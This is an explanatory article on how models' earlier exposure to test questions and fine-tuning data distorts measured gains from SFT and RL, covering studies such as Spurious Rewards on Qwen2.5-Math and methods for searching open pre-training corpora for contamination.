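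The larger Qwen model's GSM8K score jumped when it was trained on the leaked questions, then fell back to the level of its clean counterpart. By the end of pre-training, the contaminated models' advantage was generally close to zero, so a check at that point would have found no problem. After fine-tuning, they were ahead again, by at most 4 points. The gap exceeded 2 points in both mathematics and programming for every model tested, except for the smallest Qwen model after SFT on GSM8K. By the identity above, an advantage that grows from 0 to 3 points adds 3 points to the measured gain, and the researcher would credit them to clean training data.

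SFT usually produced the larger gap. Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the contaminated models on two benchmarks they had not leaked, GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for programming, to find out whether the models had become better at the task or only at the leaked questions. The contaminated models had almost no additional advantage on these benchmarks after SFT, but a smaller, positive one after RL, which suggests that some of what they had learned from the leaked questions was useful elsewhere.

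For mathematics, they summarize the comparison in a single number, the contamination-gap difference:

d = (GSM8K score, contaminated − GSM8K score, clean) − (GSMPlus score, contaminated − GSMPlus score, clean)

Both contaminated scores come from the same model, and both clean scores come from its counterpart after the same kind of fine-tuning. In another invented example, the contaminated model gets 64% on GSM8K and 41.5% on GSMPlus after SFT, and the clean model gets 60% and 41%. This gives d = (64 − 60) − (41.5 − 41) = 3.5 points, which is the part of the contaminated model's GSM8K advantage that does not carry over to GSMPlus. In the experiments, d grew with model size after SFT. After RL, it shrank and turned negative for some of the larger models.

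The difference is only as reliable as the second benchmark. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model that remembers the originals may find the edited versions easier or may be misled by them. An advantage on GSMPlus is therefore weak evidence of a general skill. HumanEval is a better second benchmark for MBPP because its tasks are separate, but it has only 164 of them, so differences of a few points are mostly noise.

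Noise is also a problem for the main result. Kocyigit and Yildirim calculate a 95% interval for each gap from the number of test questions. For GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, their formula gives plus or minus 3.7 points at an accuracy of about 60%, which is larger than many of the gaps they found. The formula treats the two models' scores as independent, but both models answer the same questions, so the true uncertainty from the choice of questions is probably smaller. The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which could be larger. The consistent direction of the gaps across models and tasks is more convincing than any single gap.

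The set-up also differs from an ordinary leak. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the contamination came during extended pre-training of finished models, at a small, constant learning rate, rather than during a full pre-training run. Both the clean and the contaminated models also received 6.5 billion tokens of OpenMath-Instruct, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions, so even the clean models had trained heavily on the task before fine-tuning. The starting checkpoints may also have been contaminated. Neither developer publishes its corpus, and Qwen2.5 is under suspicion because it improves at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. If the models had already been trained on GSM8K, the experiment measured the effect of five additional copies, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of the first five.

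### When fine-tuning lowers the score

A similar experiment with heavier contamination produced a different result. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on the MATH training split. With fewer than 10 copies in the corpus, fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test set. At 10 copies it made no difference, and above that it raised the loss.

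Fine-tuning still made the heavily contaminated models a little better at mathematics, though they lost much of what they had memorized about the test. When Schaeffer and colleagues checked them on MATH problems altered to have new numbers and answers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. A researcher who looked only at the original test would conclude that the dataset did harm.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that they introduced the contamination in pre-training from scratch, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim added it to models that were already trained. The number of copies is at least as plausible an explanation for the different results. Five copies followed by a long stretch of clean text left almost no advantage to lose, so fine-tuning could only add to it. Hundreds of copies left a very large advantage, which any forgetting during fine-tuning reduced. Both findings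 fit the same identity, with a positive difference in one case and a negative difference in the other. However, the MATH models were so small that they could solve almost none of the problems without memorization, and there was only one model for each condition, so the threshold of 10 copies should not be applied to larger models.

Magar and Schwartz, who introduced the measures of memorization and exploitation, began the practice of measuring contamination both before and after fine-tuning. When they repeated fine-tuning with different random seeds, some seeds led to high exploitation and others to good performance on unseen questions. Two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were among the three worst for unseen questions. A single fine-tuning run can therefore exaggerate or hide the effect of a leak.

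Magar and Schwartz found exploitation after early contamination, but not when the contaminated text came last under a falling learning rate. This appears to contradict Bordt and colleagues, who found that models forget early questions most. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but one difference is that Magar and Schwartz measured exploitation after fine-tuning. Early exposure may leave traces that do not show up in the base model's scores, which would agree with what Kocyigit and Yildirim saw.

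### Training on examples the model has already seen

Very little of this evidence concerns exposure to the training split, the kind to expect when someone fine-tunes OLMo 2 on a FLAN task. Bordt and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim varied only the test questions. Magar and Schwartz put the labelled training examples into the pre-training corpus, but they compared test questions that the same model had and had not seen, so exposure to the training split did not vary. A few recent experiments come closer, although they were mainly designed to find out when to use good data, not to study contamination.

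The largest experiment is by Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, a project led by NVIDIA. They trained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each. They trained one model only on general text, mathematics and code. For another, they replaced a fifth of that mix with 1.2 million long worked solutions from the OpenThoughts project. They then fine-tuned both models on the same OpenThoughts solutions.

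| Benchmark | Not seen before: score before → after | Gain | Already seen: score before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.74 → 81.24 | 21.50 | 65.20 → 86.58 | 21.38 |
| MATH-500 | 34.60 → 69.90 | 35.30 | 40.00 → 79.05 | 39.05 |
| MMLU | 61.67 → 52.14 | −9.53 | 61.45 → 62.90 | 1.45 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.59 → 39.45 | 6.86 | 32.34 → 48.63 | 16.29 |

In the invented example, exposure to the training split halved the gain. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, the gain stayed the same on GSM8K and grew on the other three benchmarks. They tested the base models and the fine-tuned models with different software and prompts, so the size of each gain means little. But they tested both pairs of base and fine-tuned models in the same way, so the difference between the pairs' gains is more trustworthy.

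The solutions average more than 10,000 tokens each, and the whole set holds roughly 12 billion. If the set filled its fifth of the trillion pre-training tokens, the model went through it about 17 times in pre-training, and then about four more times in fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues, who had wondered whether so much repetition would cause overfitting, conclude that the second exposure reinforced the first. Doubling the fine-tuning data for the unexposed model did not make up for the lack of earlier exposure. Its average score was 34.01, compared with 37.33 for the exposed model after the normal amount of fine-tuning.

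This comparison has a weakness, because the exposed model had also been trained in long reasoning generally. Any large set of worked solutions might have had the same effect, even one that shared no examples with the fine-tuning data. A model pre-trained with NVIDIA's much larger and more varied Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 had not seen the OpenThoughts solutions in advance, yet it did better still, averaging 46.70 after the same fine-tuning on OpenThoughts. Broad task exposure raised the final score more than exposure to the exact training examples did.

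A fourth model, whose pre-training included both collections, allows a fairer test because it differed from the Nemotron model mainly in having seen some OpenThoughts solutions. Before fine-tuning, their averages were practically equal, at 64.07 for the model with both collections and 64.09 for the Nemotron model. After fine-tuning on OpenThoughts, the model that had already seen some of the solutions scored 50.95 on a harder set of benchmarks, and the other scored 46.70. Earlier exposure to the training split therefore added 4.25 points to the fine-tuned result, even though it had no visible effect on the average starting score.

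Each condition had only one pre-training run, and although the models' average starting scores were equal, their scores on individual subjects differed. On MATH-500, the model with both collections started almost 9 points behind. Still, the result suggests that the starting score is not a reliable way to judge whether a model has seen a dataset.

Exposure also appears to have widened the gap in scores between fine-tuning datasets. Models with reasoning data in their pre-training averaged about 45 after fine-tuning on OpenThoughts and about 31 after fine-tuning on the larger collections, a difference of nearly 14 points. The averages that Akter and colleagues report for the model without such data imply that OpenThoughts led there too, but by only about 5 points.

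Akter and colleagues write that the benefit of early reasoning data grows at every later stage, but their figures do not support this for RL. On the eight benchmarks they used after both SFT and RL, the model pre-trained with both collections led the unexposed model by 20.8 points after SFT and by 18.7 after RL. RL raised the unexposed model's average by 1.8 points and lowered the exposed model's by 0.3, so the model with more earlier exposure gained less at this stage, as in the invented example.

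### Equal scores with different histories

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, mixing in none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the data they would later use for fine-tuning. In the main experiment, that data was text about music. They then fine-tuned each model on the full music dataset until its loss on held-out music text stopped falling.

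At that point, the models were almost level, regardless of what they had seen in advance. A model that has already read the music data should start with a lower loss on such text, so its measured improvement must be smaller. The gain also shrank in the invented example, but here the exposed model did not finish ahead.

The difference appeared when Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Models that had seen more of the music data in pre-training forgot less of it. The same pattern held when they replaced the music data with FLAN, and in experiments with a billion-parameter model.

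They explain it with a network of two linear layers, simple enough to analyse exactly. In such a network, the strength of a feature is the product of a weight in each layer. Each weight's update depends on the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can change. Ordinary pre-training leaves the features that only the music data use at zero, so fine-tuning has to alter features that music shares with other subjects. Later training on chemistry then overwrites them. If music makes up a fraction α of the pre-training data and a feature has strength β within the music data, its effective strength in pre-training is αβ. Once αβ exceeds a threshold, which can happen with a small α if β is large, the network learns a separate feature for music, and training on chemistry does not overwrite it.

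Earlier exposure can mislead research on forgetting. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes OLMo 2 on FLAN tasks, then on medical text, to test a method that is supposed to preserve the FLAN skills. The skills may last because of the method, or because the model first acquired them in mid-training. The researcher could not detect the second possibility from the score after the first round of fine-tuning.

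In these experiments, the models saw the fine-tuning data at most once in pre-training. Feng and colleagues also kept the total exposure at exactly one pass and moved part of that pass from fine-tuning into pre-training. The more they moved, the worse the models did immediately after fine-tuning, so seeing the data earlier did not fully replace training on it later.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a larger benefit from mixing specialized data into pre-training. Models trained this way started fine-tuning with a lower loss on the specialized text, generalized better as fine-tuning continued, and kept more of their general abilities. Akter and colleagues found something similar, but the immediate benefit disappeared in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

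The size and even the sign of the distortion therefore depend on the amount of exposure, the model and the length of fine-tuning, so subtracting a fixed amount from a published gain cannot correct it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) examines replay, which mixes some of the original pre-training data into fine-tuning, and finds that the best recipe also depends on how much the base model has already seen of the target task. For some tasks, a good recipe removed the need to include the target data in pre-training. The method that works best on a model with no earlier exposure may therefore not be the best for a model that has had a lot.

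## Has earlier exposure misled research on fine-tuning?

Earlier exposure has very likely misled some research on reinforcement learning (RL) for mathematics. Many of those studies used one family of base models, Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on much of a popular test. Researchers still dispute how much of the reported improvement came from the leaked questions. Earlier exposure also raises doubts about the claim that models learn to follow instructions after very little fine-tuning, but the main results held up on a base model whose developer had not deliberately trained it on instruction data.

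### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

RL for mathematics normally rewards a model for correct final answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO, a form of RL that compares several answers to the same question. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, which consists of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

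Rewarding correct answers raised this score by 29.1 points. Rewarding a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the required box, right or wrong, by 13.8. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

The result cast doubt on other work. Shao and colleagues cite ten papers whose conclusions rest on experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tested two recent methods on a wider range of models. One uses the model's own most common answer as the reward, and the other trains on a single problem. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often did not help others. A researcher who tested only Qwen models would have credited the method with a gain that depended on the model.

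### Completing half a problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations for Qwen's improvement from random rewards. One was contamination, meaning that Qwen's pre-training data included the MATH-500 problems and their solutions, and RL with any reward helped the model recall them. The other was that Qwen is better at mathematics than Llama, and a strong model can benefit even from noisy training. If ability were the cause, random rewards should also help on problems the model had never seen.

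To check for contamination, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it wrote the remaining 40% exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

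In one case, Wu and colleagues supplied only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which is about how many such *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama generated a different question about divisors.

Mathematical ability cannot explain this pattern. A good mathematician might guess how some problems end, but should do about as well on the 2025 AIME problems as on the 2024 ones. The AIME comparison covers only 30 problems a year, but MATH-500 is large enough to leave little doubt that Qwen had seen many of its questions.

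It is harder to tell whether the model had also memorized the answers. Given only the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. But it could have recalled the rest of a question and then solved it without having memorized the answer. The comparison with Llama is also of little use, because the Llama base model correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete problems under otherwise identical conditions.

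A low completion rate does not prove that a model never saw the benchmark. The base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but the version released after further training completed only 5.8%. Both presumably share the same pre-training, so the later training seems to have hidden the memorization.

### Training on new arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers and operations. Since they generated the problems after Qwen2.5's release, the model could not have memorized them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on another 300, and did the same with ten-step problems.

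The answers are often long decimals that the model rarely gets exactly right, so an all-or-nothing reward would have taught it little. For a model's answer *a* and the correct answer *b*, the reward was instead

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 10 and the model gives 10.2, it loses 0.1 for the absolute error and 0.01 for the relative error, and receives 0.89.

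With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Performance collapsed with inverted rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that these results rule out mathematical ability as the explanation and point to contamination.

The results count against ability as a sufficient explanation, but they don't rule it out. Wu and colleagues report that spurious rewards produced small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which faded as the problems got longer. They attribute these gains to the model learning the answer format. Long decimal arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new to the model, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might be useless on RandomCalculation.

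Competition problems from before and after the training cutoff allow a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the cutoff of every model they tested, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. This fits the contamination explanation, but the difference is uncertain because there are so few problems.

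### The prompt template and the starting score

Part of the apparent improvement came from a low starting score. Chat models receive each request inside a template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. A base model may never have trained on that template. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official template and 72.2% without it.

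In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model's score rose from 49.4% to about 71% with random rewards and to about 78% with correct rewards. Measured from the other group's baseline of 72.2%, the gain from random rewards disappears and the gain from correct rewards shrinks to about 6 points. The two groups did not test under identical conditions, so the comparison is rough.

Even an irrelevant prompt can recover most of the difference. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team behind the original experiment, one such prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined the starting scores in several RL papers, argue that RL should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

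Wu and colleagues interpret the return to the no-template score as a sign of recall. However, a model that adapted to the template would show the same improvement without any leaked questions. Other models in their tests fit this simpler explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the version already fine-tuned for conversation, scored only 1.4 points lower with the template, and spurious rewards barely improved it. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct scored about 5 points lower with the template, so it also had much less to regain than the Qwen base model.

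### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues argue instead that random rewards bring out the model's existing tendency to write code in its answers. Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%.

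To test whether the code helped, they made each model begin its answers by announcing that it would use Python. Qwen's score rose by 15 points, while Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. They also tried withholding the reward from any answer that contained Python. Rewarding the answer format then no longer helped Qwen, but rewarding wrong answers still raised its score on MATH-500. Code therefore explains only some of the improvement, and they present it as a case study, not a full explanation.

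They also report that the model remained accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which memorized answers cannot explain. They conjecture that Qwen had seen many solutions with code in pre-training. If so, their account also involves earlier exposure, but to a method rather than to the test questions. In both cases, pre-training supplied an ability that a researcher would credit to RL.

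It is odd that random rewards favour any habit, because GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so random upward and downward pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to clipping, which limits how far training can shift a token's probability before the model generates new answers. With their setting, the upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, while a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Training can therefore strengthen choices the model already prefers more easily than rare ones.

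When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer brought a reliable gain, though a few runs improved by chance. Their 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation. Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but argue that the choices it strengthens on MATH-500 are memorized answers.

### Gains outside Qwen

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as explanations for the gains from random rewards. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often did better without it. They also found that random rewards could help R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. It improved with clipping, and without clipping its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150.

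This shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but it is poor evidence against contamination. Chen and colleagues state that the original Llama model and the stronger model it learned from both show contamination on MATH-500. In their other comparison, the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less despite possible contamination, which suggests only that contamination is not enough by itself.

They propose that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose that *n* of the *G* answers to a question are correct. On average, random rewards remove n(G − n)/G units of the advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But this is the whole advantage, so on average random rewards do not push the model towards correct answers. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models,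 but it does not explain why they improve.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) challenges the contamination explanation more directly, arguing that surprising RL results depend more on how well the model and the task already match, and can occur without contamination. Its evidence includes results on two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, that it classifies as uncontaminated but well matched to the models. Contamination could still have inflated the MATH-500 results, since leaked questions are one reason a model may already do well on a task.

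### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by measuring perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. During training with wrong rewards, perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the questions and answers together. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues take this pattern in Qwen as a sign that it was retrieving answers instead of reasoning.

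They traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in part of those layers, accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they considered leaked fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on their LiveMathBench sample stayed at 70%. Strengthening or weakening a few neurons in layer 18 could also raise or lower MATH-500 scores by about 4 points.

The weak point is their method of identifying leaked questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, but a model that had only adjusted to the template would show the same change. In their later tests, the base model also scored 78% on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions, so many of its earlier failures probably depended on the test conditions. They treat MinervaMath as contaminated too, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of that benchmark's problems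 in Wu and colleagues' test.

Their most informative experiment weakened the relevant neurons only when a detector found signs of recall. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, but none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. The intervention made 19 of the 128 answers (about 15%) wrong again, so these answers depended on this pathway. The others may reflect adjustment to the template, the coding habit or recall that the intervention did not reach.

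Qwen's exposure to MATH-500 is well established, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recall. Anyone evaluating an RL method can take the same precautions either way. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random rewards as a control. If random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones, the gain is weak evidence for the method. Olmo 3 is a useful addition to such tests because Ettinger and colleagues decontaminated its mid-training data.

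### Following instructions after very little fine-tuning

The choice of base model also matters for research on instruction following. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on data that seemed inadequate for teaching them to follow instructions. One experiment used the 1,030 answers from LIMA, a small instruction dataset, without the instructions. Others used examples of a single task, such as writing a poem to match a title. Most of the resulting models still responded sensibly to a wide range of requests.

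One explanation is that a model learns how answers relate to instructions during ordinary pre-training, and a little fine-tuning is enough to bring this out. But if the pre-training data included an instruction dataset such as FLAN, pre-training already included a form of instruction tuning. The small dataset would then only reactivate what the model had learned from the larger one, and the finding would be much less surprising.

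Hewitt and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They had no guarantee that Llama-2-7B's developers had left out instruction data, so they repeated the experiments with OLMo-7B-Feb2024. Its developer, Ai2, had said publicly that it did not intentionally include instruction data. They had another language model compare each tuned model's answers with those of the same base model after normal instruction tuning on LIMA. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

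| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The pattern is similar for both models, so the effect does not require instruction data to be deliberately added to pre-training. Each model competed against its own instruction-tuned version, so the win rates do not show that the two models answered equally well. They also cannot show whether instruction data would have made the effect stronger.

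Another test suggests that the base models could already match answers to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gave a higher probability to the right answer for an instruction than to an answer written for a different one. The OLMo base model did so 74.5% of the time, and its instruction-tuned version 74.3%. For Llama, the figures were 80.4% and 77.4%, so fine-tuning did not improve this ability in either model.

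The OLMo control covers only instruction data that Ai2 added on purpose. Web text also contains questions with answers, recipes and accidental copies of datasets. This matters for the claim that a model can follow instructions without ever having seen examples, but not necessarily for the weaker suggestion by Hewitt and colleagues that models learn the link between instructions and answers in pre-training. Some of the fine-tuning data may also have been familiar to the models, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge for the poems, many of which are famous.

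In another experiment, which involved no training, they adjusted Llama 2's word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules favoured ending the answer as it grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons. The experiment used only Llama 2, so it lacks the OLMo control.

OLMo 1.7-7B and its successors cannot serve as this control, because Ai2 trained them on FLAN. Instruction data also had a large effect on the Index models' starting scores, which makes the objection harder to dismiss for newer models. Repeating Hewitt and colleagues' experiments on the Index base models trained with and without instruction data would directly test how much that data contributes.

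## If the pre-training corpus is open, how do you search it?

When a developer has published a model's training data, a researcher can search it for the fine-tuning examples and the test questions. Word-for-word copies are easy to find, even in trillions of tokens, but reworded copies are much harder, and the filters most developers describe remove very few of them.

### The steps of a search

Suppose a researcher plans to fine-tune a model from the Olmo 3 family on one of the FLAN tasks. The search takes five steps.

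1. Get the data for every stage of training that came before the chosen checkpoint. For the Olmo 3 base model, these are the mixes for pre-training, mid-training and the long-context stage. Olmo 3 Instruct, which Ai2 trained further, also requires a search of its SFT, preference and RL data.
2. Strip the instruction template from each example, so that only the original fields remain, such as a passage, a question and an answer.
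3. Search for the input and the answer separately, and then for documents that contain both.
4. Choose a threshold for how much shared text counts as a match.
5. Read a random sample of the matches to estimate how many are real.

The data searched must be the version that trained the model, since a public copy can differ, as Ai2's Tulu collection does. Searching separately for the training examples and the test questions is worthwhile, because exposure to each distorts a result differently. For the last step, checking 100 matches is enough for a rough estimate. If half of them are real, the share among all matches is probably between 40% and 60%.

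### Counting shared runs of words

The usual measure of shared text is n-gram overlap, most often with runs of 13 words or tokens:

overlap = (the item's 13-grams that also occur in the corpus) ÷ (all the item's 13-grams)

An item of *m* words has *m* − 12 such runs. For example, this invented problem has 21 words and therefore nine 13-grams: "Marta's bakery sold 48 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many loaves did it sell in total?" An instruction dataset might put a 20-word template in front of it: "Please solve the following math problem and show all of your work step by step before giving the final answer." The full prompt then has 29 13-grams, of which eight lie entirely within the template, nine lie entirely within the problem, and twelve span both.

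| What the corpus contains | Overlap of the problem alone | Overlap of the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The template, with other problems | 0 of 9 (0%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| The exact problem, without the template | 9 of 9 (100%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| The problem with "Wednesday" instead of "Tuesday" | 0 of 9 (0%) | 0 of 29 (0%) |

With the template left on, a false match scores 28% and a perfect copy scores 31%. No sensible threshold can separate them, but stripping the template separates them completely. Stripping does not help with the last row, where changing one word reduces the overlap from 100% to zero. "Tuesday" is the thirteenth of 21 words, so every 13-gram in the problem includes it.

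Shorter runs are more likely to survive a change in wording. With 8-grams, the problem has 14 runs and six of them survive the change, an overlap of 43%. But shorter runs also occur by chance more often. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) measured how often runs repeat in a large part of the Pile, a public training corpus. About 1.6% of 50-character runs (roughly eight words) also occurred elsewhere in the text, compared with 7.5% of 25-character runs and 79% of 10-character runs.

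Developers have not settled on an *n*-gram length. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares the filters disclosed in nine model releases. Among the releases that give a value for *n*, the values range from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 13 is the most common. Thresholds also differ. OpenAI's check for GPT-3 counted an item as contaminated if a single *n*-gram matched, whereas the filter for OLMo 2 required 10% overlap.

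Some items are too short for any of these settings. The statement about Joey Heindle in the ANLI example has fewer than 13 words, so it contains no 13-gram. A program has to search for the whole statement as one string, or for the statement and its passage together.

### Indexes for trillions of tokens

Researchers build an index of the corpus once and then query it for each example, because scanning the whole corpus for each of several thousand examples would take far too long.

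*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, with the suffixes sorted alphabetically. The paper's toy example is the string *aabaca*. With positions numbered from 0, the sorted suffixes are *a* (position 5), *aabaca* (0), *abaca* (1), *aca* (3), *baca* (2) and *ca* (4), so the suffix array is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4.

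Suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other in this list. To count the letter *a*, a program finds the first and last suffixes that start with it. These are the first and fourth entries, so *a* occurs four times. To find each end of the block, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain that end, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps for a list of a trillion entries. The real index uses tokens instead of letters, and the search string can be any length.

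The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. For RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes up about 10 terabytes. One machine with 128 processors built it in about two days, and counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The program can also retrieve the documents that contain a phrase, or several phrases at once, as the third step of the search requires.

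Liu and colleagues put indexes of Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4 online. Their Dolma index covers 3 trillion tokens, so it can't be an index of Dolma 1.7, the 2.3-trillion-token version to which Ai2 added FLAN. Someone who searched this index for FLAN examples could wrongly conclude that OLMo 1.7-7B had never seen them.

Marone and Van Durme chose a much smaller structure, a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, a program applies several hash functions to it. Each function gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up a string, the program computes its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the string is definitely not in the filter. If all are 1, it is probably there, although other strings may have set the same bits.

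To save space, an index can store only consecutive, non-overlapping 50-character pieces of the corpus. A query then checks every run of 50 characters in the item. A copied passage of 99 characters or more always contains a complete piece, but a shorter one may not, so the search can miss it.

About one lookup in 1,000 gives a false alarm. A 300-character item requires 251 lookups, so it has about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm, and a single match is weak evidence. When matches are exactly 50 characters apart, they probably come from neighbouring tiles, and the program joins them into a chain. Long chains are very unlikely to arise by chance. Marone and Van Durme used this method to find that the Pile contained a complete document from the English–Inuktitut test set of a 2020 translation workshop.

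They also compared the size of several structures with the size of the text.

| Method | Size relative to the text | Can show the surrounding document | Can find inexact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the files | 1.0 (the text itself) | Yes | No |
| Full-text search index | 1.8 | Yes | To some extent |
| Suffix array | 1.9 | Yes | No |
| Bloom filter | 0.03 | No | No |

A Bloom filter contains no readable text, so even a developer with a private corpus could publish one. But without the surrounding document, nobody can check by hand whether a match is real. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on an open programming model, therefore combines a Bloom filter for a quick first check with a full search index for a closer look. The first check does not exclude common snippets of code, so a match may be boilerplate.

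### Where the match falls

Corpus text that matches a test item may not contain the item's answer. In 2021, Wei and colleagues checked FLAN's test sets with the procedure OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They called an item clean if no run of about 13 words from it appeared in the pre-training corpus of 2.49 trillion tokens. They then compared the model's score on the clean items with its score on the whole test set. If leaked items had inflated the results, the model should score lower on the clean items.

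| Test set | All items | Clean items | Score on all | Score on clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,536 | 61 | 22.4 | 33.0 |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 1,000 | 14 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 896 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 277 | 183 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 983 | 63.1 | 64.2 |

Across all the test sets, Wei and colleagues found that clean items did not tend to score lower. Almost every DROP item counted as contaminated under their rule, but in 99.6% of cases the overlap was only in the passage, and it never covered both the question and the answer. In SQuADv2, another reading test, the question and answer both matched in only five of 11,153 cases. Nearly all of this overlap is fact exposure, probably as harmless as the exposure to ANLI's passages.

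PIQA and ReCoRD, which tests models on filling gaps in news stories, were the exceptions. Their items ask for the best continuation of a text, so a model trained on the complete sentence may be able to reproduce the answer. In 93 PIQA items, both the problem and its solution matched the pre-training data. Wei and colleagues marked their results for both datasets with an asterisk because scores on the clean items were more than 1% lower in relative terms.

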